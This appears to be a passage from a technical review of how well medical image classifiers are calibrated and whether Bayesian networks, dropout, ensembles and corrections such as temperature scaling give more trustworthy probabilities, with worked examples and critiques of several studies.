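A hospital cannot run the exact calculation, which takes tens of millions of epochs even on tiny photographs, and scans are much larger. The evidence also gives it little reason to try. Small datasets leave more weights unconstrained. In a comparison by Izmailov and colleagues, HMC trained on 50 handwritten digits classified 53.4% of test digits correctly, and an ordinary network classified 66.4%. With 100 training digits they scored 65.4% and 74.3%, and with 1,000 they were equal. A thousand scans may not be enough for HMC to match an ordinary network, because a scan has many more pixels than a digit, so the training images could leave many more weights unconstrained.

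When Wenzel and colleagues reduced their training sets, the unsharpened posterior held up better on photographs than ordinary training, whose cross-entropy rose steeply. For the text classifier, the posterior deteriorated faster than ordinary training. A small dataset is therefore not in itself a reason to use or avoid a Bayesian network. It does increase the influence of the prior, which has a hundred times as much weight relative to the data with 2,000 scans as with 200,000, and researchers still have no reliable way to choose a prior.

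Developers of medical classifiers commonly augment their images, and many use labels that several doctors agreed on. Either practice can make $T=1$ the wrong temperature, so the hospital should choose the temperature, or the width of the prior, by testing on patients held back from training. The network's uncertainty is then partly fitted to those patients, as in temperature scaling, and the fit may fail on a new scanner.

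When a last-layer Laplace approximation is applied to a large network pretrained on other images, the hand-picked width of the prior largely determines how much the method lowers confidence. Kristiadi and colleagues proved, for two-class ReLU networks, that confidence falls steadily as the prior widens and returns to the ordinary network's value as the width approaches zero. A wide prior lowers confidence on unfamiliar images but also makes the network underconfident on familiar ones.

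*Torch-Uncertainty* (Lafage, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) presents a software library that includes variational networks, Monte Carlo dropout, Laplace approximations, deep ensembles and stochastic-gradient sampling. The library can also combine them, for instance in an ensemble of Laplace approximations. This makes it easier to test several methods on the same scans, although each method keeps its approximation errors. A small deep ensemble is the sensible baseline, because ensembles came close to HMC on clean photographs and were much more robust than HMC on corrupted ones. A more formally Bayesian method should have to beat it on the hospital's own held-out patients, including some from a scanner that is not in the training set.

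## How well calibrated ordinary networks are on medical images

Theory does not determine how large a given network's calibration error will be on a given kind of scan. On medical images, the measured gap between confidence and accuracy ranges from about one percentage point to more than twenty. A simple correction after training removes much of the larger gaps, so a Bayesian network needs to be compared with both corrected and uncorrected ordinary networks.

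### Sixteen networks on four image collections

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Trainable Calibration Method for Neural Networks on Medical Imaging Classification*, tested four convolutional networks on each of four public collections. DDSM (mammograms), RSNA and Mendeley V2 have two classes each, and Kather 5000 (microscope images of tissue) has several. Liang and colleagues froze layers pretrained to classify everyday photographs and trained a few new ones on top with cross-entropy. The table gives averages over two training runs, in per cent. Its last two columns show the ECE with temperature scaling and with DCA, an extra loss term.

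| Collection | Network | Accuracy | ECE | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, DCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSNA | AlexNet | 83.8 | 1.1 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| RSNA | ResNet-50 | 85.7 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| RSNA | DenseNet-121 | 85.0 | 1.0 | 8.1 | 0.8 |
| RSNA | SqueezeNet | 86.7 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| DDSM | AlexNet | 67.7 | 21.6 | 6.6 | 5.9 |
| DDSM | ResNet-50 | 72.0 | 18.4 | 3.1 | 8.0 |
| DDSM | DenseNet-121 | 70.8 | 18.0 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
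| DDSM | SqueezeNet | 68.5 | 21.7 | 4.6 | 8.1 |
| Mendeley V2 | AlexNet | 85.9 | 16.9 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| Mendeley V2 | ResNet-50 | 85.2 | 14.8 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Mendeley V2 | DenseNet-121 | 83.3 | 11.4 | 7.5 | 2.9 |
| Mendeley V2 | SqueezeNet | 87.4 | 18.7 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Kather 5000 | AlexNet | 90.6 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Kather 5000 | ResNet-50 | 93.6 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Kather 5000 | DenseNet-121 | 93.9 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
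| Kather 5000 | SqueezeNet | 89.3 | 3.7 | 4.4 | 2.7 |

Calibration depended far more on the image collection than on the network. The four networks averaged 85.3% accuracy on RSNA and 85.4% on Mendeley V2, but their average ECE was 1.9% on RSNA and 15.4% on Mendeley V2, so a developer could not have told from accuracy alone which probabilities to trust. The worst calibration was on the mammograms. If all of AlexNet's calibration error there was overconfidence, its average confidence was about 89% on images that it classified correctly 68% of the time, in a task where guessing between two equally common classes would score 50%.

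Liang and colleagues attribute the poor calibration to overfitting. In one network, the loss on the training images kept falling after the seventh epoch while the loss on the test images rose, a pattern that growing weights produce. They suggest that networks trained on Kather 5000 avoided the problem because the dataset is large for such an easy task, but they did not test this by training on fewer of its images.

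A network with a low average calibration error can still be badly calibrated in one bin. Maximum calibration error (MCE) is the gap between confidence and accuracy in the worst bin, and on Kather 5000 it averaged 27 percentage points while ECE averaged 3. The worst bin may contain only a handful of images, in which case the 27 points are mostly noise. A high MCE is therefore a reason to look at the reliability diagram, but a poor basis for ranking networks.

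Comparing ECE between patient groups can mislead, because ECE tends to be higher when a group is small. Suppose a skin-cancer network gives every patient a confidence of 0.80 and is right for 80% of patients whatever their skin colour. If the test set has 5,000 photographs of light skin and 50 of dark skin, chance alone produces an ECE of about 0.5 percentage points for the larger group and 4.5 for the smaller. A researcher could easily conclude that the network is less well calibrated for dark-skinned patients. A fairer check is to draw many random samples of 50 from the larger group and count how often their ECE is at least as high as the smaller group's.

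### Where the weights start

Liang's networks all started with weights learned from everyday photographs. Sambyal, Niyaz and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Calibration of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Classification*, compared three ways of training. Some networks started from random weights, and others were fine-tuned from ImageNet weights. A third set also started from ImageNet weights, but during fine-tuning the computer rotated each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the network had to predict the angle as well as the diagnosis. The extra task needs no work from doctors, because the computer sets the angle.

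The study used retinal photographs in five grades of diabetic eye disease and patches of lymph-node tissue with or without tumour. The training sets had 500, 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 images, and the networks had 11, 23 or 66 million weights. On the retinal photographs, the rotation task improved calibration on all six measures, for every network and every size of training set, with similar or better accuracy. The improvement was largest in the network with 66 million weights. It was smaller on the tissue patches. Training from random weights sometimes gave even better calibration, but the accuracy was much lower.

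On the retinal photographs, pretraining improved the Brier score for every network and training set but had mixed effects on ECE. These results do not conflict, because pretraining made the networks more accurate, and the Brier score reflects accuracy as well as calibration.

Sambyal and colleagues examined the networks' weights to explain the differences in calibration. On the retinal photographs, the network trained from random initial weights had the widest spread of weights, the best calibration and the worst accuracy. That seems to contradict the idea that large weights cause overconfidence. But ResNets use batch normalisation, which rescales the output of most layers, so the spread of the weights in those layers is a poor guide to the size of the logits. With only three ways of training to compare, the correlation is weak evidence in either direction.

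The smallest dataset had 317 chest X-rays, some from patients with COVID-19, and about 63 of them were kept for testing. The largest network had a lower ECE with plain pretraining, but a lower adaptive calibration error, which puts equal numbers of predictions in each bin, with the rotation task. The test set is too small to show which method gives better calibration, and many published medical classifiers have test sets not much larger.

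### Whether larger and more accurate networks are still worse

Guo and colleagues' 2017 finding came from networks trained on everyday photographs, and it held less well for models developed a few years later. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) found that the newest image models, especially those without convolutions, were among the best calibrated. Model size and amount of pretraining did not fully explain the differences in calibration, so the team concluded that architecture matters a great deal.

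Results on medical images don't consistently support the 2017 pattern either. On Mendeley V2, Liang's four networks follow it exactly, with ECE rising as accuracy rises. On the mammograms, the two more accurate networks had the lower ECE. The old pattern survives in Sambyal's smallest collection among networks that started from random weights. The larger ones were less accurate and less well calibrated, because 317 X-rays are far too few to train millions of weights.

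Current practice is to fine-tune a foundation model, a large network pretrained on a very big general collection of images. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 networks on eight tasks, four of them medical, and found that fine-tuned foundation models were consistently better calibrated than networks trained from scratch. They also varied network size separately and found that the improvement came from the pretraining, not from the size.

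Models that answer questions about medical images show a similar trend. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) reports that the calibration error of the Qwen3-VL family on a set of radiology questions was 0.281 with 2 billion weights, 0.240 with 8 billion and 0.213 with 32 billion. Each drop is only one or two times the variation between repeated runs, so the trend is suggestive, but it is certainly not the one the 2017 result would predict. This evidence gives a hospital that fine-tunes a pretrained network no reason to choose a smaller or less accurate one for better calibration. All these models were still poorly calibrated before correction.

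### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling, which Albzour and Lam applied to their Pap smear classifier, puts a positive number $T$ into the softmax formula:

$$q_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

A value of $T$ above 1 lowers confidence. The developer chooses the $T$ that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on validation images.

Suppose that a two-class network gives each of 100 validation images a gap of 4 between its two logits. Its confidence is then 0.98 every time, but it classifies only 80 of the images correctly. The log-likelihood is best when the confidence equals 0.80. That requires $4/T = \ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39$, so $T = 2.89$. Applied to three new patients, this gives:

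| Patient | Gap between logits | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.998 | 0.889 |
| B | 4 | 0.982 | 0.800 |
| C | 2 | 0.881 | 0.667 |

The correction changes the confidences a lot, but with two classes it never changes their order. A clinic that sends the least certain third of its patients to a doctor would therefore send patient C with or without the correction.

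A clinic that refers every patient with a confidence below 0.90 would have referred only C before temperature scaling and would refer all three patients afterwards. It could have referred the same three without scaling by using a cut-off of 0.998, which corresponds to 0.90 on the corrected scale. After scaling, a confidence of 0.90 should correspond to about 90% accuracy, but scaling does not help if the network is more confident about patients it misclassifies than about those it classifies correctly.

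When there are three or more diagnoses, dividing the logits by a temperature $T$ can change the order in which a clinic refers images. Suppose one image has logits 2, 1 and −8, and another has logits 2, 0 and 0. Their confidences are 0.73 and 0.79, so a clinic that refers the least confident predictions first would start with the first image. With $T = 2$ the confidences become 0.62 and 0.58, and the clinic would start with the second. The new order isn't necessarily better, because the developer chose $T$ to fit the probabilities, not to rank the images.

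In Liang and colleagues' experiments, temperature scaling helped when the calibration error was large. In the eight cases with an ECE above 11%, it lowered the average from 17.7% to 4.8%. In the eight cases with an ECE below 4%, it worsened six and raised the average from 2.4% to 3.7%. For DenseNet on RSNA, ECE rose from 1.0% to 8.1%. They point out that the temperature depends only on the validation set, so it can harm a network that was already well calibrated. A developer should therefore check the corrected probabilities on another set of patients and be ready to keep the original ones.

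### Changing the loss

Other corrections act during training. Label smoothing replaces the targets of 1 and 0 with softer ones:

$$y_k^{\text{smooth}} = (1-\alpha)\,y_k + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

With two classes and $\alpha = 0.05$, label smoothing sets the target for the correct diagnosis to 0.975. The loss on an image is then lowest when the correct class's logit exceeds the other by $\ln(0.975/0.025) = 3.66$, whereas with ordinary targets the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. This removes the incentive for the weights to grow without limit. But label smoothing sets the same target for an obvious cancer and a doubtful one, so it limits confidence without indicating which images are ambiguous.

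Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy of each image by $(1-p)^\gamma$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct diagnosis. Under cross-entropy, an image with $p = 0.5$ adds about 7 times as much to the loss as one with $p = 0.9$. Under focal loss with $\gamma = 3$, it adds about 800 times as much, so images that the network already classifies well soon have little effect on training. In a two-class example from Wang, focal loss with $\gamma = 5$ improved calibration, while accuracy fell from 83.8% to 83.4%.

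Liang and colleagues' own proposal, DCA, adds the calibration gap of each training batch to the loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{cross-entropy} + \beta\,\bigl|\text{accuracy} - \text{mean confidence}\bigr|$$

Over the sixteen cases, DCA lowered the average ECE from 10.1% to 3.5%, compared with 4.3% for temperature scaling. DCA rarely did harm where ECE was already low. On the mammograms, where the error was largest, temperature scaling did better, with an average of 4.4% against 7.4% for DCA, which also lowered AlexNet's accuracy by almost five points. The developer has to choose $\beta$ for each network.

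DCA also can't restrain a network that classifies every training image correctly. Its extra term compares confidence with accuracy on those images, so when accuracy is perfect, the term is smallest at a confidence of 1. DCA therefore depends on the network still making mistakes in training, which is more likely with frozen layers than when the network adjusts every weight.

All three methods change what the network learns, so unlike temperature scaling, they can change how patients are ranked even with two classes. ECE and accuracy do not measure whether the new ranking is better for deciding whom to refer.

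### What happens on a new scanner or in another hospital

Roschewitz and colleagues tested these corrections on shifted images. Their four medical tasks were:

| Task | Training images | Shifted test images |
|---|---|---|
| Breast density in mammograms, four classes | 169,758 from one scanner model | Five other scanner models, and a second image type from the original one |
| Chest X-rays, disease or no finding | 129,732 from the CheXpert collection | 25,000 from the MIMIC-CXR collection |
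| Diabetic eye disease, five grades | 35,126 from the United States | 1,744 from France and 3,662 from India |
| Tissue slides, two classes | 272,192 from three hospitals | 119,958 from two other hospitals |

Without any correction after training, networks trained with both label smoothing and entropy regularisation, a loss term that rewards less concentrated probabilities, were the best calibrated on shifted images. They had the lowest ECE on seven of the eight tasks, and neither technique was as consistent alone. After a correction such as temperature scaling, the choice of loss no longer mattered much, and neither label smoothing nor focal loss consistently beat plain cross-entropy.

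The most reliable correction for a single network was to include non-medical photographs of textures when fitting the temperature. Roschewitz and colleagues added about 10% as many of these photographs as there were validation images, and labelled each one as equally likely to belong to every class. This improved calibration on shifted images in all eight tasks, including the medical ones, and worked as well as a more elaborate method that gives each image its own temperature.

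In the earlier example with 100 validation images, adding ten textures, each with the same logit gap of 4 and a label of 50% for each class, lowers the average target for the predicted class from 0.80 to 85/110, or 0.77. The best temperature rises from 2.89 to 3.27, and the network becomes three points underconfident on familiar images. If a new scanner reduced accuracy to 70% without changing the logit gaps, the network would be seven points overconfident on its images, compared with ten points under ordinary temperature scaling. The textures lower confidence on all images, which helps on the new scanner only because accuracy is lower there.

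Roschewitz and colleagues found this trade-off on the chest X-rays, retinal photographs and tissue slides, where the corrections that did best on shifted images often did worse on familiar ones. Density-aware calibration, which adjusts the temperature according to how unusual an image is for the network, was less dependable. It greatly improved calibration on mammograms from other scanners, made it worse on the tissue slides in some combinations, and had little effect on the chest X-rays. The advice on textures reverses for ensembles, because textures often made their calibration worse.

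Temperature scaling cannot correct for a change in how common a disease is, which occurred in two of the medical tasks. Suppose a network is perfectly calibrated in a clinic where half the patients are ill, and then moves to one where a tenth are, but sick and healthy patients otherwise look the same in their images. Every patient's odds of disease are a ninth of what they would be in the first clinic, so a patient whose risk would be 0.80 there has a risk of 0.31 in the second. Correcting the network's predictions requires subtracting 2.2 from the logit for disease. Dividing the logit by $T$ cannot do this, because a prediction of 0.50 stays at 0.50 for every $T$. A hospital that knows how common the disease is among its own patients can make the subtraction without retraining the network.

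### Chatbots that read scans

Overconfidence also affects general chatbots, which are not image classifiers and often state their confidence in words or on a scale. The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India tests them on difficult radiology cases with a benchmark called Radiology's Last Exam, or RadLE. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists correctly diagnosed 83% of the 50 cases in the first version and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro 51%. RadLE 2.0 has 200 cases and asks for a confidence rating from 0 to 4 with each diagnosis. An answer at full confidence earns full marks if it is correct and loses as many if it is wrong, while "I don't know" scores zero, so answering at full confidence gains marks on average only if the answer is right more than half the time. The Decoder's *AI chatbots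 reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that the radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro came close to the radiologists. Several models would have scored much higher if they had declined to answer more often, especially the open-weight and specialised medical models, which attempted nearly every case.

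Training can reduce this kind of overconfidence too. In *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026), reinforcement learning that rewarded a report-writing model for stating suitable confidence reduced its ECE from 31.0% to 3.4%, while the quality of its reports stayed about the same.

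## Bayesian networks compared with ordinary networks on diagnostic images

A Bayesian network could improve on an ordinary one in three separate ways. Its probabilities could be closer to the true risks. Its uncertainty could be higher on the images it gets wrong, so that a doctor can review those first. Its uncertainty could also be higher on images unlike the training images, such as scans from a new machine. Many studies of medical images measure only accuracy or only one of these properties, and readers can easily mistake a gain on one for a gain on all three.

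### A Bayesian network for breast tissue

The breast tissue study by Thiagarajan and colleagues shows how such a comparison works and where it can go wrong. The researchers compared a Bayesian CNN, trained with Bayes by Backprop, with VGG-16, a deterministic network pretrained on ImageNet photographs. The task was to find invasive ductal carcinoma, the most common type of breast cancer, in a public dataset of 277,524 patches of 50 by 50 pixels. The patches came from 162 slides on which pathologists had marked the cancer, and 28% of the patches show cancer. The researchers kept a fifth of the patches for testing. They also built a second Bayesian CNN in which the slope of one layer's ReLU was random and learned.

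| Network | Parameters (millions) | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Share of cancer patches found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, pretrained | 134.33 | 90.8% | 86.8% | 75.5% |
| Bayesian CNN | 1.86 | 88.5% | 88.0% | 78.2% |
| Bayesian CNN, random slope | 1.11 | 89.0% | 88.4% | 78.9% |

The first Bayesian CNN made about 10% fewer errors than VGG-16. Its accuracy was almost the same on training and test patches, which supports the claim that the prior and the random weights limit overfitting.

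The comparison doesn't show that the weight distributions caused the gain. Thiagarajan and colleagues retrained only two layers of VGG-16 and left the others as they were after training on everyday photographs, while the Bayesian CNN learned every layer from breast tissue. A deterministic network with the Bayesian CNN's architecture, or a VGG-16 with all its layers fine-tuned, would have separated the effect of the weight distributions from the effect of the training. The paper's significance test compares only the two Bayesian networks with each other, so it doesn't separate these effects.

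The test patches may also have been too easy. The researchers shuffled the patches before splitting them and don't mention separating them by slide. Each slide supplied about 1,700 patches on average, so a random split puts patches from almost every slide in both the training and test sets. Patches from one slide share its staining and often show neighbouring tissue, and a network that picks up those features will do better on the test set than on a new patient. Both networks had this advantage, but the Bayesian CNN may have gained more because all its layers were trained on the slides.

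Rączkowska, Możejko and colleagues (2019), in *ARA*, used a similar split for a Monte Carlo dropout network that classifies colorectal tissue. They randomly divided 5,000 patches that came from only ten slides. Neither study measured accuracy on slides from new patients.

### What the referral result measures

Thiagarajan and colleagues used uncertainty mainly to decide which patches a pathologist should see. They calculated the aleatoric variance of each test patch and rescaled it by the lowest and highest values in the training set, so that it ran from about 0 to 1. Patches below 0.6 made up 77% of the test set, and the Bayesian CNN classified 94.6% of them correctly, compared with 88.0% of all patches.

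They also report that missed cancers fell from 6.2% to 2.7% and false alarms from 5.8% to 1.5%. The two lower figures add up to 4.2%, but an accuracy of 94.6% leaves 5.4% of errors. The figures agree only if the 4.2% is a share of all test patches, including the referred ones. Counted that way, errors fall under any referral rule, even a random one:

| Errors as a share of all test patches | No referral | 23% referred at random | 23% referred by uncertainty |
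|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cancers | 6.2% | 4.8% | 2.7% |
| False alarms | 5.8% | 4.5% | 1.5% |

Referring patches by uncertainty still found errors much better than chance. The network was wrong on about 34% of the referred patches and on 5.4% of the others. But the rule referred only 56% of the missed cancers, the more dangerous kind of error, compared with about 74% of the false alarms. In a test set of some 55,500 patches, about 1,500 patches with cancer would have kept the label "no cancer" without a pathologist's review.

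A deterministic network could apply almost the same rule. With two classes, the aleatoric variance, added up over both, is the average of $2p_t(1-p_t)$ over the passes, which cannot exceed 0.5. The study prints the values for twelve sample patches, and the highest is 0.474, so the maximum in the training set was probably close to 0.5. The rescaled cut-off of 0.6 then corresponds to a variance of 0.30. In the same twelve patches the epistemic variance was at most about 4% of the aleatoric variance, so the passes nearly agreed, and the average probability $\bar p$ gives almost the same result as the individual ones:

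$$2\bar p(1-\bar p) = 0.30 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \bar p = \frac{1+\sqrt{1-0.6}}{2} \approx 0.82$$

The rule therefore refers every patch with a confidence below about 0.82. Thiagarajan and colleagues did not try this with VGG-16, so their result doesn't show that a Bayesian network selects patches better than softmax confidence does. They argue that uncertainty quantification is infeasible for a deterministic network with 134 million parameters, but softmax confidence needs no extra computation, and Monte Carlo dropout and the last-layer Laplace approximation both work in networks of that size.

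The study's results tables include accuracy, precision, recall and agreement beyond chance, but not calibration error, so they don't show whether the network is right 82% of the time when its confidence is 0.82.

To explain the uncertainty, the researchers mapped the patches with t-SNE, which places similar images close together. Cancer and healthy patches formed separate groups when epistemic uncertainty was low and overlapped completely when it was high. This overlap suggests that the patches themselves are ambiguous, and aleatoric uncertainty should measure that ambiguity. The result is another sign that the two kinds of uncertainty are hard to separate in practice, although a three-dimensional map may hide differences among 7,500 pixel values that a network could detect.

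### Bayesian networks that were less accurate

Nolde and Lasowski, in *The Upper-Rhine Artificial Intelligence Symposium UR-AI 2021* (Schäfer and Quint, 2021), attempted a similar conversion with DenseNet-121, a much deeper convolutional network with 121 layers. They used ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays with labels for 14 diseases. In the Bayesian version, every convolutional and fully connected layer had random weights.

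The first Bayesian network failed to learn. Its AUC fell to 0.5, no better than chance, and the researchers stopped training after 17 epochs. They then searched for better training settings, gave diseased cases more weight in the loss, and centred the priors on weights pretrained on ImageNet. The heavier weighting helped considerably, but the pretrained weights did not. On 432 test images, the final Bayesian network had an AUC of 0.658, compared with 0.834 for the deterministic one.

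The Bayesian network's uncertainty was no more useful than its diagnoses. On most test images, it gave each disease a probability between 0.6 and 0.8. For one X-ray that showed two of the diseases, the averaged predictions indicated all fourteen. The mean aleatoric variance was 0.212, which is $p(1-p)$ for $p$ of about 0.7, so it only reflected that the network gave roughly the same answer to everything. On six further test sets, the AUC ranged from 0.45 to 0.67, while the aleatoric variance stayed between 0.208 and 0.217. The Bayesian network did better on the F2 score, which counts missed disease more heavily than false alarms. It scored 0.255 against 0.102 for the deterministic network, probably because a network that reports nearly every disease misses few.

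Nolde and Lasowski suspect that the weights started with too wide a spread and that training could not reduce it. They had given the priors a variance of 1. A filter weight of 0.05 with a spread of 1 is almost pure noise, and in a deep network the noise from each layer carries into the next.

Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente (2026), in *Calibrated Bayesian Deep Learning for Explainable Decision Support Systems*, started from much narrower distributions. They trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on HAM10000, a public collection of photographs of seven kinds of skin lesion, then centred each weight's distribution on its trained value and set the spread to 1% of that value. The Bayesian network did learn, but its accuracy was 81%, compared with 84% for the ordinary ResNet-50. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the seven lesion types, fell from 69% to 64%. Adding a loss term they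 designed raised balanced accuracy to 66%.

Those differences are small for a test set of 754 photographs, where three percentage points are about 23 images. The rarest lesion had only eight test photographs, so classifying one of them differently changes balanced accuracy by almost two points. Xu and colleagues used one random seed for all experiments, so the study doesn't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

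*Risk-Aware Machine Learning Classifier for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (Mobiny, Singh and Nguyen, 2019) reports that Monte Carlo dropout raised the accuracy of a DenseNet-169 on the same collection from 81.35% to 83.59% without adding parameters. One plausible reason for the contrast is that dropout keeps the usual training method, while variational inference also has to learn a spread for every weight. The accuracies of the two studies are not comparable, because Xu and colleagues removed repeated photographs of the same lesion.

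### A rare heart disease and 47 patients

Supporters of Bayesian networks often recommend them for small datasets, and Bargagna, De Santi and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks in Medical Imaging Classification*, tested that idea with a better control than the breast tissue study had. They classified PET images, which show where a radioactive tracer collects in the body, from patients with one of two types of cardiac amyloidosis and from controls. In this disease misfolded proteins build up in the heart, and the two types need different treatments. The deterministic, dropout and Bayesian networks all had the same architecture. Of the 47 patients, 38 supplied the training and validation images and the other nine supplied the 210 test images. The table gives averages over five training runs, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets:

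| Network | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 98.8% (0.8) | 77.1% (2.9) |
| Dropout in training only, rate 0.5 | 97.5% (1.3) | 78.2% (3.6) |
| Monte Carlo dropout, rate 0.5 | 90.1% (1.0) | 77.3% (2.1) |
| Bayesian, variational | 83.8% (2.9) | 78.3% (2.0) |

The test showed no clear difference in accuracy among the four networks. The Bayesian network was 1.2 percentage points more accurate than the deterministic one, but accuracy varied by more than that between training runs. The test set had only nine patients with about 23 images each, so one patient who is hard to classify could change the accuracy by as much as 11 percentage points. The standard deviations don't include this uncertainty because every run was tested on the same nine patients.

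Bargagna and colleagues put more weight on the gap between validation and test accuracy. The gap was 22 points for the deterministic network and 6 for the Bayesian one, and they interpret this as a better ability to detect unfamiliar inputs. But the Bayesian network's gap was smaller because its validation accuracy was lower, while test accuracy hardly differed. The validation images came from the same patients as the training images, so the deterministic network could score highly by recognising patients. The smaller gap is good evidence that the Bayesian network memorised patients less and that its validation accuracy would mislead a developer less, but it doesn't show that the network can detect unfamiliar images.

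The uncertainty estimates provide better evidence for the Bayesian network. For each image, the researchers sampled 100 networks and counted how many agreed with the majority diagnosis. In the Bayesian network, agreement averaged 89% when the diagnosis was right and 75% when it was wrong. With Monte Carlo dropout, it averaged 89% and 81%, so the Bayesian network separated its errors from its correct answers more clearly. If we treat agreement as confidence, both networks were still overconfident. The Bayesian network's agreement averaged about 86%, while its accuracy was 78%.

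The study doesn't compare this separation with the deterministic network's softmax confidence. The Bayesian network also didn't solve the hardest part of the task, which was recognising controls. All four networks recognised only about half of the control images, compared with about 95% or more of the images from one type of amyloidosis.

### Which method gives better probabilities

Deep ensembles have the best support here, but there is less medical evidence for them than their reputation suggests. In *Enhancing Multi-Label Thoracic Disease Diagnosis with Deep Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification*, Laksara and Thayasivam (2025) compared dropout with an ensemble of nine networks on ChestX-ray14. They split the images by patient, so no one's X-rays appeared in both the training and test sets. For dropout, they added a dropout layer just before the last layer of a DenseNet-121 and ran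 30 passes.

| | One DenseNet-121 | Monte Carlo dropout | Ensemble of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.847 | 0.836 | 0.856 |
| Negative log-likelihood | not reported | 0.253 | 0.192 |
| Brier score | not reported | 0.063 | 0.048 |
| ECE | not reported | 0.759 | 0.073 |

Laksara and Thayasivam call the dropout network's ECE of 0.759 a catastrophic failure, but it cannot be an ordinary calibration error. Within each bin, the gap between the average predicted risk and the share of patients with the disease is at most the average of $|p-y|$, where $y$ is 1 for disease and 0 for none. That average is at most the square root of the Brier score. So

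$$\mathrm{ECE} \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|p_i-y_i| \;\le\; \sqrt{\text{Brier}} = \sqrt{0.063} \approx 0.25$$

One possible cause is that the calculation compared the predicted risk of disease with the accuracy of the yes-or-no answer. An X-ray with a predicted risk of 0.05 and no disease would then count as a correct answer with 5% confidence.

The log-likelihood and Brier score are more plausible, and both favour the ensemble. But the comparison was unequal, because the ensemble mixed several architectures and two loss functions, and the researchers chose its members from 14 candidates partly by their results on the test set. They also reported no calibration figures for a single ordinary network, with or without temperature scaling. The study shows that the nine-network ensemble beat this version of dropout, but not how much a hospital would gain from the ensemble over an ordinary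 network corrected after training.

They also split the ensemble's uncertainty into an aleatoric part, which averaged 0.307, and an epistemic part, which averaged 0.024, and concluded that better labels would help more than better networks. That may well be right, because the labels in ChestX-ray14 come from software that extracts them from radiologists' reports. But the split is weak support for it, because the aleatoric part also depends on how common a disease is. A disease that is almost always absent is easy to rule out. The ensemble was poor at recognising pneumonia, with an AUC of 0.72, and good at recognising effusion, or fluid around the lungs, with an AUC of 0.91. Yet its aleatoric uncertainty was lower for pneumonia (0.25) than for effusion (0.42).

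Xu and colleagues measured accuracy versus uncertainty (AvU), the share of images on which the network is either right and certain or wrong and uncertain, given a cut-off for "certain". Mobiny and colleagues had defined the same measure in 2019 under another name. Xu and colleagues compared a Bayesian network with and without their extra loss term on two tasks besides skin lesions. For chest X-rays they also applied temperature scaling with two temperatures, one for confident and one for doubtful predictions.

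| Task | Bayesian network | Accuracy | AvU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, three classes | Standard | 95% | 0.43 |
| | Extra loss | 97% | 0.90 |
| | Extra loss and two temperatures | 97% | 0.95 |
| Retinal photographs, five grades | Standard | 80% | 0.68 |
| | Extra loss | 81% | 0.76 |
| Retinal photographs, balanced training set | Standard | 82% | 0.61 |
| | Extra loss | 82% | 0.79 |

If a network is certain about every image, its AvU equals its accuracy. A chest X-ray network with 97% accuracy that was always certain would score 0.97, higher than any network in the table. The same holds in every row, so the rise in AvU partly reflects the network becoming more certain about all images.

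The retinal results are similar. A useful uncertainty estimate is higher for wrong answers than for right ones. In the standard network trained on all the photographs, the average uncertainty was 0.85 for wrong answers and 0.34 for right ones. The extra loss lowered these to 0.65 and 0.19, which shrank the difference from 0.51 to 0.46. With the balanced training set, the difference shrank from 0.55 to 0.40. On the chest X-rays, however, it grew from 0.26 to 0.45, and to 0.58 with the two temperatures. None of these comparisons includes a deterministic network.

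### Which method ranks its mistakes best

With two classes, the entropy and total variance of the averaged prediction both rise as its confidence falls towards 0.5, so ranking patients by any of the three gives the same order. A Bayesian network can therefore improve on softmax confidence only if averaging over weights changes the confidence itself or a rule uses the epistemic part of the uncertainty separately.

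The earliest large medical test was *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection* (Leibig, Allken and colleagues, 2017), which used dropout to estimate uncertainty when diagnosing diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, from photographs of the retina. Dropout captured uncertainty better than more straightforward alternatives, and referring uncertain cases improved performance on the rest. Mobiny and colleagues reached 90% accuracy on skin lesions in a workflow that sent 35% of cases to physicians.

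Rączkowska and colleagues tested whether the epistemic part of uncertainty, which Bayesian methods add, is useful. They ran 50 dropout passes for each colorectal patch and calculated the entropy of the average prediction, which measures total uncertainty, and the mutual information, which measures the epistemic part as disagreement between passes. Misclassified patches tended to have the highest uncertainty. The researchers then used the measures to choose training images, starting with 320 patches and adding 160 at a time. Choosing by entropy sped up learning by roughly 45% compared with choosing at random, and it also beat mutual information. They did not test the entropy of a single pass without dropout, so it is unclear how much the 50 passes contributed.

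They also found that some patches the network misclassified with very low uncertainty had wrong labels in the dataset. A referral rule would leave such patches with the network, and researchers would count them as confident errors. Some of the errors that no uncertainty estimate seems able to catch may therefore be labelling mistakes.

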